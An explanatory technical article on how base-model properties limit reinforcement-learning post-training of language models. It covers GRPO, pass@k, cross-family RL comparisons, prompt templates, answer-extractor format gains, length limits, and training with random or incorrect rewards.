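# How a Base Model's Properties Determine What Post-Training Can Produce

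## What base models and post-training are, and how one can limit the other

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build one in two phases. They first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In the second phase, called post-training, they train the base model further, by imitation and by reward, until it answers questions and solves problems reliably.

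Post-training starts from the knowledge and habits the base model already has, and its reinforcement learning part works only on text that the model itself writes. The same procedure can therefore improve one base model a lot and another hardly at all, as researchers found with Qwen and Llama, the open model families of Alibaba and Meta. Researchers disagree about how, and how much, the base model determines the outcome.

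### One question through the stages of training

One small example problem is to count the positive divisors of 360. The quick way is to factor 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5, add one to each exponent and multiply, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

During pretraining, the model processes web pages, books and code, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make each actual next token more probable. That text includes worksheets and forum threads on divisors. If someone types the question into the base model, the model continues it as such text usually continues. The continuation may be a solution, or it may just as well be the same question about 540, because worksheets put one question after another. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, describes a base model that had learned a fact but not the habit of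 answering and stopping. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but narrows the data to material the developers consider valuable, such as textbooks, code and worked solutions. For the divisor problem, this means more documents in which someone factors a number and multiplies. Lambert describes mid-training as the high-quality end of pretraining but counts it among the tools of post-training. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, places it under pretraining and describes it as preparation for reinforcement learning. Here, "base model" means the model at the end of mid-training.

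Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers write or generate pairs of a prompt and a good response, here the divisor question and a short solution ending in 24. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that it counts only the response tokens, and the learning rate is usually ten to a hundred times lower. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million such examples. Many recipes, including Tülu 3, then add a round of training on judgments about which of two responses is better.

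In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at the divisor problem instead of being given an example solution. A program compares each final answer with 24 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Tülu 3 introduced the name in late 2024 and used RLVR in a small stage of about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 made RLVR the central part of post-training, which consisted of SFT on more than 100,000 filtered reasoning samples, a long RLVR run, a second SFT round on about 800,000 samples, and a last round of mixed RL. Some researchers skip SFT and apply RL directly to the base model, which is called zero RL.

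A base model can limit post-training with RLVR, because RLVR can only select among solutions the model generates. SFT, by contrast, can train the model on solutions it would never have generated.

### How GRPO turns rewards into changes

Much of the research on RLVR uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a form of PPO that needs fewer computing resources. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second network and compares the model's answers with one another.

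For the divisor problem, the current model writes a group of G answers, say eight. The checker scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65 and the others −0.38 each, so rarer successes get more weight. Lambert treats this as a bias with two sides. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, but removing the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, weakens the training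 signal from a single right answer to a hard question.

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update then raises the probability of tokens in the better answers and lowers it for tokens in the worse ones, by maximizing this objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{u_{i,t}}{G\,|o_i|}\right]$$

$$u_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

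$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

The symbols, in turn:

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and 𝔼 for the average over questions q and the groups of answers sampled for them.
- o_i is the i-th answer, |o_i| its length in tokens, o_{i,t} its t-th token and o_{i,<t} everything before that token.
- u_{i,t} is what a single token contributes. The double sum averages it over the tokens of each answer and then over the G answers.
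- π_θ is the probability under the model as it now changes, π_old the probability under the model that wrote the answers, and ρ the ratio of the two.
- The function clip holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε, where ε is a small number, often 0.2.
- D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference model, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Some later recipes leave this term out.

Because of the minimum, the clip limits only increases in probability for tokens in good answers and only decreases for tokens in bad ones. Once a token in a good answer is more than 1+ε times as probable as before, raising its probability further adds nothing to the objective, so training stops pushing it up. Training stops pushing down a token in a bad answer once its probability falls below 1−ε times the old value. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives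 an example with ε = 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that, where the clip binds, a token's probability can rise by at most ε times its old value.

With clipping, tokens that the base model rarely produces gain probability in small steps, but they can still become common. A token that earns a positive advantage in every round of sampling, and grows by 20% each time, goes from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5 in about 22 rounds. Clipping can take effect only if the trainer makes several updates on the same answers, because the probability ratio ρ equals 1 right after sampling. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per round, while *DAPO* made sixteen and raised the upper limit on ρ to 1.28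 to let rare tokens grow more per round.

### Pass@k, and why the starting success rate matters

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For one question with success probability p, it equals 1 − (1−p)^k, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k at a large k indicates whether the model can produce a correct answer at all.

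Researchers have to estimate p. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting the measured accuracy into the formula gives values that are consistently too low. The paper's remedy is to sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k answers drawn from the n without replacement include a correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 16, this gives a pass@8 of 0.77, while putting the measured accuracy into the formula gives 0.66.

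Pass@k also measures what GRPO has to work with, because a group of eight rollouts contains a success with a probability of exactly pass@8. If all eight rewards are equal, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, give the chance of such a group as (1−p)^n + p^n for n rollouts, and note that n is usually 8 or 16. The complement is the share of groups with both right and wrong answers:

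| Success probability p | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

Suppose one base model solves problems like the divisor question three times in ten and another once in a thousand. Out of 1,000 such questions with eight rollouts each, about 942 groups produce a signal for the first model and about 8 for the second, even if the recipe, data and compute are identical. More rollouts help, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, but at p = 0.001 more than nine groups in ten would still produce no signal.

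Average accuracy can hide the problem. *I-SDPO* (2026) points out that the share of all-wrong groups depends on how success is spread over the questions. A base model that always solves three questions in ten and never solves the other seven would score 30% but produce no groups with both right and wrong answers.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) shows a group of eight failures on a programming task. Four rollouts hit the 8,192-token limit without calling the code interpreter, and a fifth was cut off after one failed call. The other three ran the interpreter up to the turn limit and settled on a flawed algorithm. A human teacher would give these failures very different marks, but GRPO's gradient, the direction in which it changes the parameters, was exactly zero.

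Empty groups also dilute the gradient from the rest of the batch, because the loss averages over all rollouts, including those with zero advantage. *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that about 40% of the batch had zero advantage on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks for agents, and that cutting this share to 28% made the gradient 1.16 times as large. Rare successes also give a noisy signal. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the update from successes then rests on very few samples, often one, and that a lucky guess reinforces the bad reasoning that led to it, because all tokens share the advantage. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across checkpoints between the share of all-wrong questions and performance. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that fails more questions completely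 will tend to score lower anyway.

All this holds for methods that subtract the group mean. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean with a fixed reference, so every answer in an all-wrong group gets −1 and the update pushes the model away from all of them. Another approach is to make hard problems easier by having the model begin partway through a reference solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) did this with problems of which plain GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts, and a substantial share of those that had given no signal became learnable.

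### Ceiling, speed and character

"The base model limits post-training" can mean that the base model determines how good the model can get, how fast it improves, or which behaviors training strengthens. Papers and commentary often conflate these three claims, though each needs different evidence.

In the example of rare successes, a success rate of 0.001 slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Only a rate of zero would create a ceiling for this method. With a finite budget, slow learning and a ceiling look alike, so a short training run that stalls doesn't prove there is a ceiling. Researchers who want to compare learning speed need learning curves from different base models trained with the same recipe. Evidence for a ceiling requires runs long enough to level off, more than one recipe, and pass@k at large k measured before and after training.

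*DeepSeekMath* made an early form of the ceiling claim. RL on its 7-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of majority votes among samples but left pass@k flat on two mathematics benchmarks, and the paper concluded that RL had made correct answers the model could already give more likely. It also suggested that its own setup might be the cause, since it took all its questions from the SFT data and used plain sampling. *DAPO* illustrates how a training recipe can limit results even when the base model can do better. Plain GRPO took the Qwen2.5-32B base model to 30 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the improved recipe took the same base model to 50.

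Lambert says that base models determine "the vast majority of the potential" of a final model and that post-training draws it out. He compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, on which a good team can still gain a great deal in a season. For example, one small open model's benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 after its developers changed only the post-training. But he expects his view to hold mainly for light post-training. Reinforcement learning used only about 5% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, and its share has been growing in later models.

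Researchers have to read a model's answers to see how it solves problems, because different methods can earn the same final score. Asked how many divisors 360 has, one base model may factor 360, another may test every number up to 360, and a third may write a short program. All three reach 24 and earn the reward, so RL strengthens whichever method the model already used. To detect this, researchers have to count behaviors in the rollouts before and after training. To test whether a behavior in the base model caused the result, they then have to change that behavior and train again.

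Most public evidence on any of the three comes from open models of roughly 0.15 to 70 billion parameters, tested on mathematics and code, where a program can easily check the answer. Chen and colleagues, for example, used models of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters and tested them mainly on one mathematics benchmark, MATH-500. Developers of the leading commercial models have not published their full training processes.

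## The same RL recipe applied to different model families

Researchers can test whether the base model affects the outcome of RL by running the same recipe on many base models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, two models from Mistral, and six from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. (8B means 8 billion parameters.) The recipe was zero RL with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Each model trained on about 8,000 questions from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5.

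### Ten base models

Zeng and colleagues had to adjust the recipe before it worked on all ten models. Many recipes at the time rewarded format as well as correctness, usually by requiring the final answer to be in a LaTeX box. The team tried a rule that gave −1 to any response without the box, so a correct answer outside a box scored worse than a wrong answer inside one. Llama-3.1-8B had trouble producing the format. Its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start but lost accuracy later in the run. The team therefore rewarded only correctness in the main runs.

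Question difficulty mattered as much. Mistral-7B did worse the harder its training questions were, and its training collapsed on MATH levels 3 to 5. Before RL it solved only 4.2% of MATH-500, a 500-question test drawn from MATH, so most groups of eight rollouts on the harder levels would have contained no correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, had lower accuracy and gave shorter responses when it trained on easier questions.

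In the main runs, each model got questions suited to its ability. In the table, easy means GSM8K and MATH level 1, medium means MATH levels 1 to 4, and hard means MATH levels 3 to 5. The scores are average accuracy in percent over six mathematics tests. The last column leaves out GSM8K, the easiest of the six.

| Base model | Questions | Before RL | After RL | Gain | Gain without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
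| Mistral-7B | easy | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | easy | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | easy | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | hard | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | medium | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | hard | 18.5 | 36.1 | 17.6 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hard | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | hard | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 | 21.8 |
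| Qwen2.5-14B | hard | 43.2 | 56.8 | 13.6 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | hard | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 | 18.6 |

Every model improved, and the Qwen models gained no more on average than the other four (15.5 points against 16.2). The order of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation between scores before and after RL is 0.93). Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B made most of their gains on GSM8K, which also made up most of their training data. On the other five tests they gained 5 to 6 points, while Qwen2.5-7B gained 17. Because the three models trained on different questions, the table can't show how much of that gap comes from the base model. Mistral-Small-24B gained the most on those five tests, so a base model outside the Qwen family can also improve a lot.

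Zeng and colleagues also scored the base models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, but scored the trained models with random sampling. This probably makes the gains look smaller than they were. Before RL, Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.0% on the 2024 AIME with greedy decoding, but averaged 4.5% when they sampled 32 responses per question.

### Longer responses and new behaviors

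Responses grew longer in nine of the ten models. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses went from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 within 80 training steps. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can process only about 4,000 tokens at once.

A longer response doesn't necessarily contain more reasoning. Mistral-7B wrote incoherent text in a mixture of languages, often up to the length limit. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO can also make responses longer. Its standard objective divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one, and wrong answers tend to get longer during training. Zeng and colleagues had removed this division, so it can't explain the growth in length they saw.

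To find out what the extra tokens contained, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label four behaviors in responses to olympiad problems: backtracking after an error, verifying intermediate results, setting subgoals and enumerating cases. The changes differed widely between base models:

- In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% of responses.
- In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and enumeration became three to four times as common.
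- Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B already showed these behaviors often and changed little.
- The two smallest Qwen models mainly learned to set subgoals.
- Mistral-7B developed none of the four to any noticeable degree.

In DeepSeek-Math-7B, words like "wait" and "recheck" stayed rare throughout training while the labeled behaviors increased, so counting such words would have missed much of the increase.

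Verification may not have been new to the models in which it increased. Liu and colleagues examined six base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, and found some self-reflection in nearly all of them before any RL. They counted a question if at least one of eight responses to it contained self-reflection. Such a count can include behavior that is too rare to show up as a percentage of all responses but that RL can still reinforce. More self-reflection also doesn't guarantee better answers. Liu and colleagues compared responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying zero RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, and found that those with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without on nearly half of the questions.

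Zeng and colleagues also used Mistral-Small-24B to test the earlier finding in *DeepSeekMath* that RL leaves pass@k flat. On two sets of competition problems, pass@k was 13 to 30 points higher after RL for k up to 128. This is evidence against the view that RL only reorders answers the base model already gives often, but it covers one model, and larger values of k could still be tested. An attempt also counts as a failure under pass@k if the model never stops writing or states its answer in a form the checker can't parse, as raw base models often do.

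### SFT before RL

Zeng and colleagues tested whether SFT would prepare the same Mistral base model for RL. They fine-tuned it on OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset, for different numbers of steps and then ran the same RL on each version. Without SFT, the model reached an average of 49.6 after RL. With SFT first, the average after RL fell to 48.2 for 10 steps of SFT, 44.6 for 20, 38.9 for 200, and about 34 for 1,000 or more.

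SFT on 15,000 short worked solutions to mathematics problems had a similar effect. The fine-tuned models started RL with higher accuracy but leveled off lower, and they developed less verification and enumeration. Neither dataset contained the long reasoning examples that DeepSeek-R1 started from, so the results don't show that SFT in general limits later RL. In the OpenHermes trial, the team also used the best score within 100 RL steps, which is too short a run to prove that SFT lowered the highest score RL could reach.

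### How a template turns a text-completer into a question-answerer

RL can reward a model's answer only if the model gives one. Liu and colleagues measured how often their six base models tried to answer 500 MATH questions, using GPT-4o-mini to judge each response. They presented each question alone and inside each of two templates, which are fixed pieces of text around the question. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering, and it ends where the thinking begins. The Qwen-Math template uses the chat markers of Alibaba's models and asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer.

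A base model given only a question may continue with more questions, but if the text also includes the opening of an assistant's reply, the model is likely to continue the reply. Of the six base models tested, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion parameters, answered least often when given only the question. The R1 template raised the answering rates of DeepSeek-V3-Base, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The three Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the questions without a template.

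Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on text that joins each question directly to its answer. Alibaba says it used question-and-answer pairs from chat data to pretrain Qwen2.5-Math, but Liu and colleagues are guessing about how it joined them. If they are right, some of what looks like zero RL on Qwen starts from a model that has already had something like SFT.

The team then gave each model its best template and measured pass@8. All six models produced correct answers often enough to give RL a signal. The Qwen2.5 models scored highest, above DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is about a hundred times the size of the 7B models. Liu and colleagues think the high scores may partly explain why most early zero RL projects chose Qwen.

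The template also affects how large the gain from RL appears. Averaged over five tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2 with no template, 26.5 with the Qwen-Math template and 0.0 with the R1 template. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 33.1, 24.2 and 7.9. Given a suitable set of questions, RL brought the smaller model to about 40 with any of the three. The measured gain would therefore be about 32 points with the R1 template and about 7 with no template, for nearly the same final score. Liu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched template first destroys ability that RL then rebuilds.

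Two independent results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B show that the apparent gain from RL depends on how the base model is evaluated. Zeng and colleagues reported that its MATH-500 score rose from 63.6% to 80.2% after RL. Liu and colleagues reported a similar score after RL, 80.0%, but their score before RL ranged from 0.0% to 69.0% depending on the template.

The first word of a response can change a base model's accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, from Alibaba's next series, with GRPO and found that the trained model habitually opened with "Alright". When they forced the base model to open the same way, its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which was 35% of the gain from RL. Most of RL's gain came from later tokens. Substituting the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4%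 of positions, recovered 90.5% of RL's gain.

### Gains in answer format

A benchmark score depends on a program, called an answer extractor, that finds the final answer in the response. If RL teaches a model to put its answer where the extractor looks, the score rises even when the answers stay the same. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect by scoring the same stored responses twice. He used extractors copied from public code, and then one of his own that accepts an answer in the box or in a plain phrase such as "the answer is B". The format share is the part of the reported gain that disappears under the second extractor:

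$$\text{format share}=\frac{g_{\mathrm{rep}}-g_{\mathrm{fix}}}{g_{\mathrm{rep}}}$$

g_rep is the gain in accuracy from the base model to the RL model as measured with a public extractor, and g_fix is the same gain measured with Lyu's extractor. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, g_rep was 30.6 points with an extractor that reads only boxed answers. On the same responses, g_fix was 9.8 points. The difference of 20.8 points is 68% of g_rep, and this percentage is the format share.

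Lyu repeated this with several extractors, two prompts and three multiple-choice tests on subjects other than mathematics, which the models had trained on. He kept only comparisons that had a clear reported gain and in which his extractor could find an answer in at least half of each model's responses. He summed the gains before dividing so that comparisons with tiny gains could not dominate the pooled result. Over 46 comparisons, the average gain was 22.5 points as reported and 4.0 points under his extractor, a format share of 82%.

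| Base model and RL release | Comparisons | Format share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleRL-Zoo | 14 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SimpleRL-Zoo | 15 | 76% to 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SimpleRL-Zero | 15 | 76% to 82% |
| Mistral-7B, SimpleRL-Zoo | 2 | 109% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO | 9 (not pooled) | 2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, SimpleRL-Zoo | 0 | no clear gain to split |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SimpleRL-Zoo | 0 | base model unreadable |

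Lyu reports a range of 76% to 87% for the three smaller Qwen pairs. The pooled share falls when he leaves out Qwen2.5-7B and rises when he leaves out either Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair, so Qwen2.5-7B is at the top of the range and the other two are below 82%. A share above 100%, as for Mistral-7B, means that he measured a small loss with his extractor and a gain with the public one.

The smaller base models mostly stated their answers in ordinary sentences. On these tests, 27% of readable responses from base models contained a box, compared with 58% from RL models. Qwen2.5-32B already boxed nearly every answer when asked to, so it had little left to learn about the format. Lyu can't say whether the 32B model differs from the smaller ones because of its size or its different RL recipe.

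The 82% depends on the prompt and the extractor. The share was 77% when language models, rather than Lyu's extractor, read a sample of the responses. An earlier trial with another prompt gave only 31% for one pair on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, because the base model often stated no answer. A public extractor that also looks for letters in the text gave 56%, compared with 83% to 85% for the two extractors that read only the box.

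These shares don't apply to the mathematics gains in the table of ten models. The box-only extractors showed almost no format gain on GSM8K and MATH-500, where both base and RL models boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers. The shares do cast doubt on some gains outside mathematics. Zeng and colleagues reported that Mistral-Small-24B rose from 31.7% to 78.8% on MMLU after RL on 8,000 mathematics questions. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 25%, so the low starting score more plausibly reflects unreadable answers than missing knowledge. Lyu did not repeat that evaluation, so the format share of the MMLU gain is unknown.

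### Gains from finishing in time

Length limits distort scores in a similar way, since a response that hits the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, split the change in pass@1 of 20 released RL models into three parts:

- Finishing, F, is the change from completing more or fewer responses within the limit.
- Reliability, P, is the change from being right more or less often in completed responses.
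- Reach is what the RL model scores on problems that the starting model completed eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same quantity with the two models exchanged.

On the remaining problems, Yang computed

$$F=\Delta f\times a_{\mathrm{RL}},\qquad P=f_{\mathrm{start}}\times\Delta a$$

where f is the share of responses a model completes, a is its accuracy on those, and Δ is the change from the starting model to the RL model. Suppose the starting model completes 50% of its responses and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 40%. After RL it completes 80% and gets 85% of those right, for a score of 68%. Of the gain of 28 points, finishing accounts for 25.5 and reliability for 2.5.

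At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the combined size of the two changes (92% on MATH-500 and 71% on physics problems). Raising the limit closed much of the gap without any training. On problems that Yang selected because RL had helped at 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%.

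Finishing responses mattered less when models could use as many tokens as they had during RL training. With that limit, the starting model completed at least 93% of its responses in 16 of the 20 cases. On physics, RL added an average of 3.2 points through reliability and 0.2 through finishing. Reach added no more than 2.1 points on any of the four test sets.

Yang started from models already trained to reason at length, and these often ran out of tokens. RL on a raw base model can have the opposite effect and leave fewer responses finished. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, trained from Qwen2.5-7B with zero RL, completed 65% of its responses within 2,000 tokens, compared with 98% for Qwen2.5-7B. Other raw base models often fail to stop, and Lyu found that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote up to his token limit on almost every question. How much RL helps or hurts by changing the number of finished responses therefore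 depends on how long the starting model's answers already are.

### Newer models and the limits of family comparisons

The ten models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* date from 2023 to early 2025. Zhang and colleagues partly update this set by applying one GRPO recipe to two Qwen3 base models from 2025 and to Llama-3.2-3B from 2024. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 71.1% to 84.4%, Qwen3-8B-Base from 76.0% to 89.3%, and Llama-3.2-3B from 46.2% to 59.3%. All three gained about 13 points, so the Qwen models still scored far higher than Llama after training.

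The Llama result is uncertain. Liu and colleagues measured 6.4% on the same test for the Llama-3.2-3B base model and 38.8% for its instruction-tuned version. Zhang and colleagues may have started from the instruction-tuned version, or their prompt may have suited the base model much better than Liu's did. Qwen still ranks above Llama in this comparison, but three models from two developers are too few to rank the current generation.

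Comparisons between model families also cannot identify which property of a base model matters. Qwen, Llama and Mistral models differ in pretraining data, architecture and tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens), and often in size. They may also differ in mid-training, which developers disclose little about. Six of the ten models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* share one developer and much of their training history, so they provide fewer than ten independent cases.

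Using the same recipe for every model would still favor some base models, because hard questions made Mistral-7B collapse and easy ones held Qwen2.5-7B back. Zeng and colleagues adjusted the recipe to each model, which lets each one learn but adds another difference between them.

Comparisons within a family remove some of these differences. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are the same size and were trained on the same hard questions, but the mathematics model started 3 points lower and finished 4 points higher. Researchers have also tested other explanations one at a time, by changing a Llama model's reasoning habits before RL and by giving several families the same mid-training.

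Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test on Llama-3.2-3B, keeping its architecture and tokenizer fixed. RL raised the original base model's average score on five mathematics tests from 3.3 to 6.8. After further pretraining on mathematical web text, RL raised the score from 6.0 to 14.8. A third version was also trained on questions joined directly to their answers, as the team suspected Qwen had been. It scored only 0.1 before RL and 20.7 after it. More mathematical data can therefore triple a Llama model's score after RL, even when the model scores lower before RL. It is still unknown whether such data also explains the gap between Llama and Qwen, because Alibaba has not published Qwen's pretraining data.

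## What happens when the rewards are random or wrong

If RL mostly strengthens abilities that a base model already has, it may not need accurate rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training one model with five different rewards, including one that ignored the model's answers. They call a reward spurious if it has little, no or negative relation to correctness. Other researchers had already reported that RL worked with a single training example or without an answer key, and Shao and colleagues wanted to know the minimum a reward has to provide for RL to work.

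Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained with GRPO on math problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. At each step, they sampled 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions and made eight updates on these 1,024 rollouts. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table gives its score after 300 steps with each reward.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points | Final score |
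|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer matches the answer key | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers sampled before RL | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| Format only | it contains a LaTeX box with something in it | 13.8 | 63.2 |
| Incorrect label | its answer matches a majority-vote answer that is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8 |

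The incorrect-label run used different questions from the other runs as well as a different reward, because the team could use only questions on which the majority vote was wrong. All scores come from the end of training, smoothed over ten steps, rather than from the best point in each run. The ranking of the rewards depends on when training stops. At step 150, the model scored 71.4% with the format reward and 65.0% with the random reward, but by step 300 the random reward was ahead.

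### Why a coin toss carries no information

When most of the model's answers are right, most of the randomly rewarded answers are right too, but this doesn't explain why random rewards work, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are right. On average, coin tosses reward six of the right answers and two of the wrong ones. The other six right answers and two wrong ones get a negative advantage of the same size, so the positive and negative updates cancel.

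The same holds for any group. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and a coin toss treats every answer alike, so each answer has the same expected advantage:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[A_i]=0\ \text{ for every answer } i$$

A_i and G have the same meaning as in the GRPO formula, and 𝔼 is here the average over coin tosses.

Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of a reward. Accuracy eventually rose by about 15 to 20 points at probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001. At 0.001, only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain any rewarded answer, which is about one group per training step. At a probability of zero, all advantages were zero and the model did not change.

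The 21.4 points therefore can't come from information in the reward. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the study, points out in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that, of the rewards tested, only the random one has advantages that don't depend on what the model writes. The format reward, by contrast, teaches the model to finish with a boxed answer.

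The experiment does not show what causes the gain. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping in GRPO. Chen and colleagues dispute this, and other researchers suspect contamination.

### Wrong labels that were partly right

The incorrect-label result is weaker evidence, because wrong labels can still contain information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of them are close to the true answer and so reward reasoning that is mostly sound. A response must also state a readable answer to match any label, so the reward partly works like the format reward.

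Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the same dataset with GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker and manual review. They removed 16.4% of the examples because their "incorrect" labels appeared to be correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the original checker had not recognized the right answer because it was written in a different notation.

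Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 remaining problems. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on clean labels, and no higher than when trained with a format reward. It still beat the base model at pass@1, but at larger k its pass@k was up to 6.1 points lower. Their learning rate was ten times Shao and colleagues', so the scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

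Training with random labels, such as a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as the answer to a problem, lowered accuracy to 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model's. This is consistent with the result for random rewards, because a random label stays attached to its question, so the same wrong answer is rewarded every time, whereas a coin toss favors no answer. The mislabeled examples can't explain the gain from random rewards, since the coin toss uses no labels.

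### Other models and newer questions

Shao and colleagues ran the same rewards on eight further models, and most of the effect disappeared outside the Qwen family:

- **Qwen2.5-7B**, the general-purpose model, started at 41.6% on MATH-500. Every reward other than the random one produced clear gains, including the incorrect labels.
- **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** started at 36.8% and gained only from informative rewards.
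- **OLMo2-7B**, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0% and gained substantially only from ground truth.

Model size mattered too. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 steps before random rewards helped, and it gained only 4.9 points on AMC, another set of competition problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) independently supports the difference between model families. It used the same kinds of random and incorrect rewards and found gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

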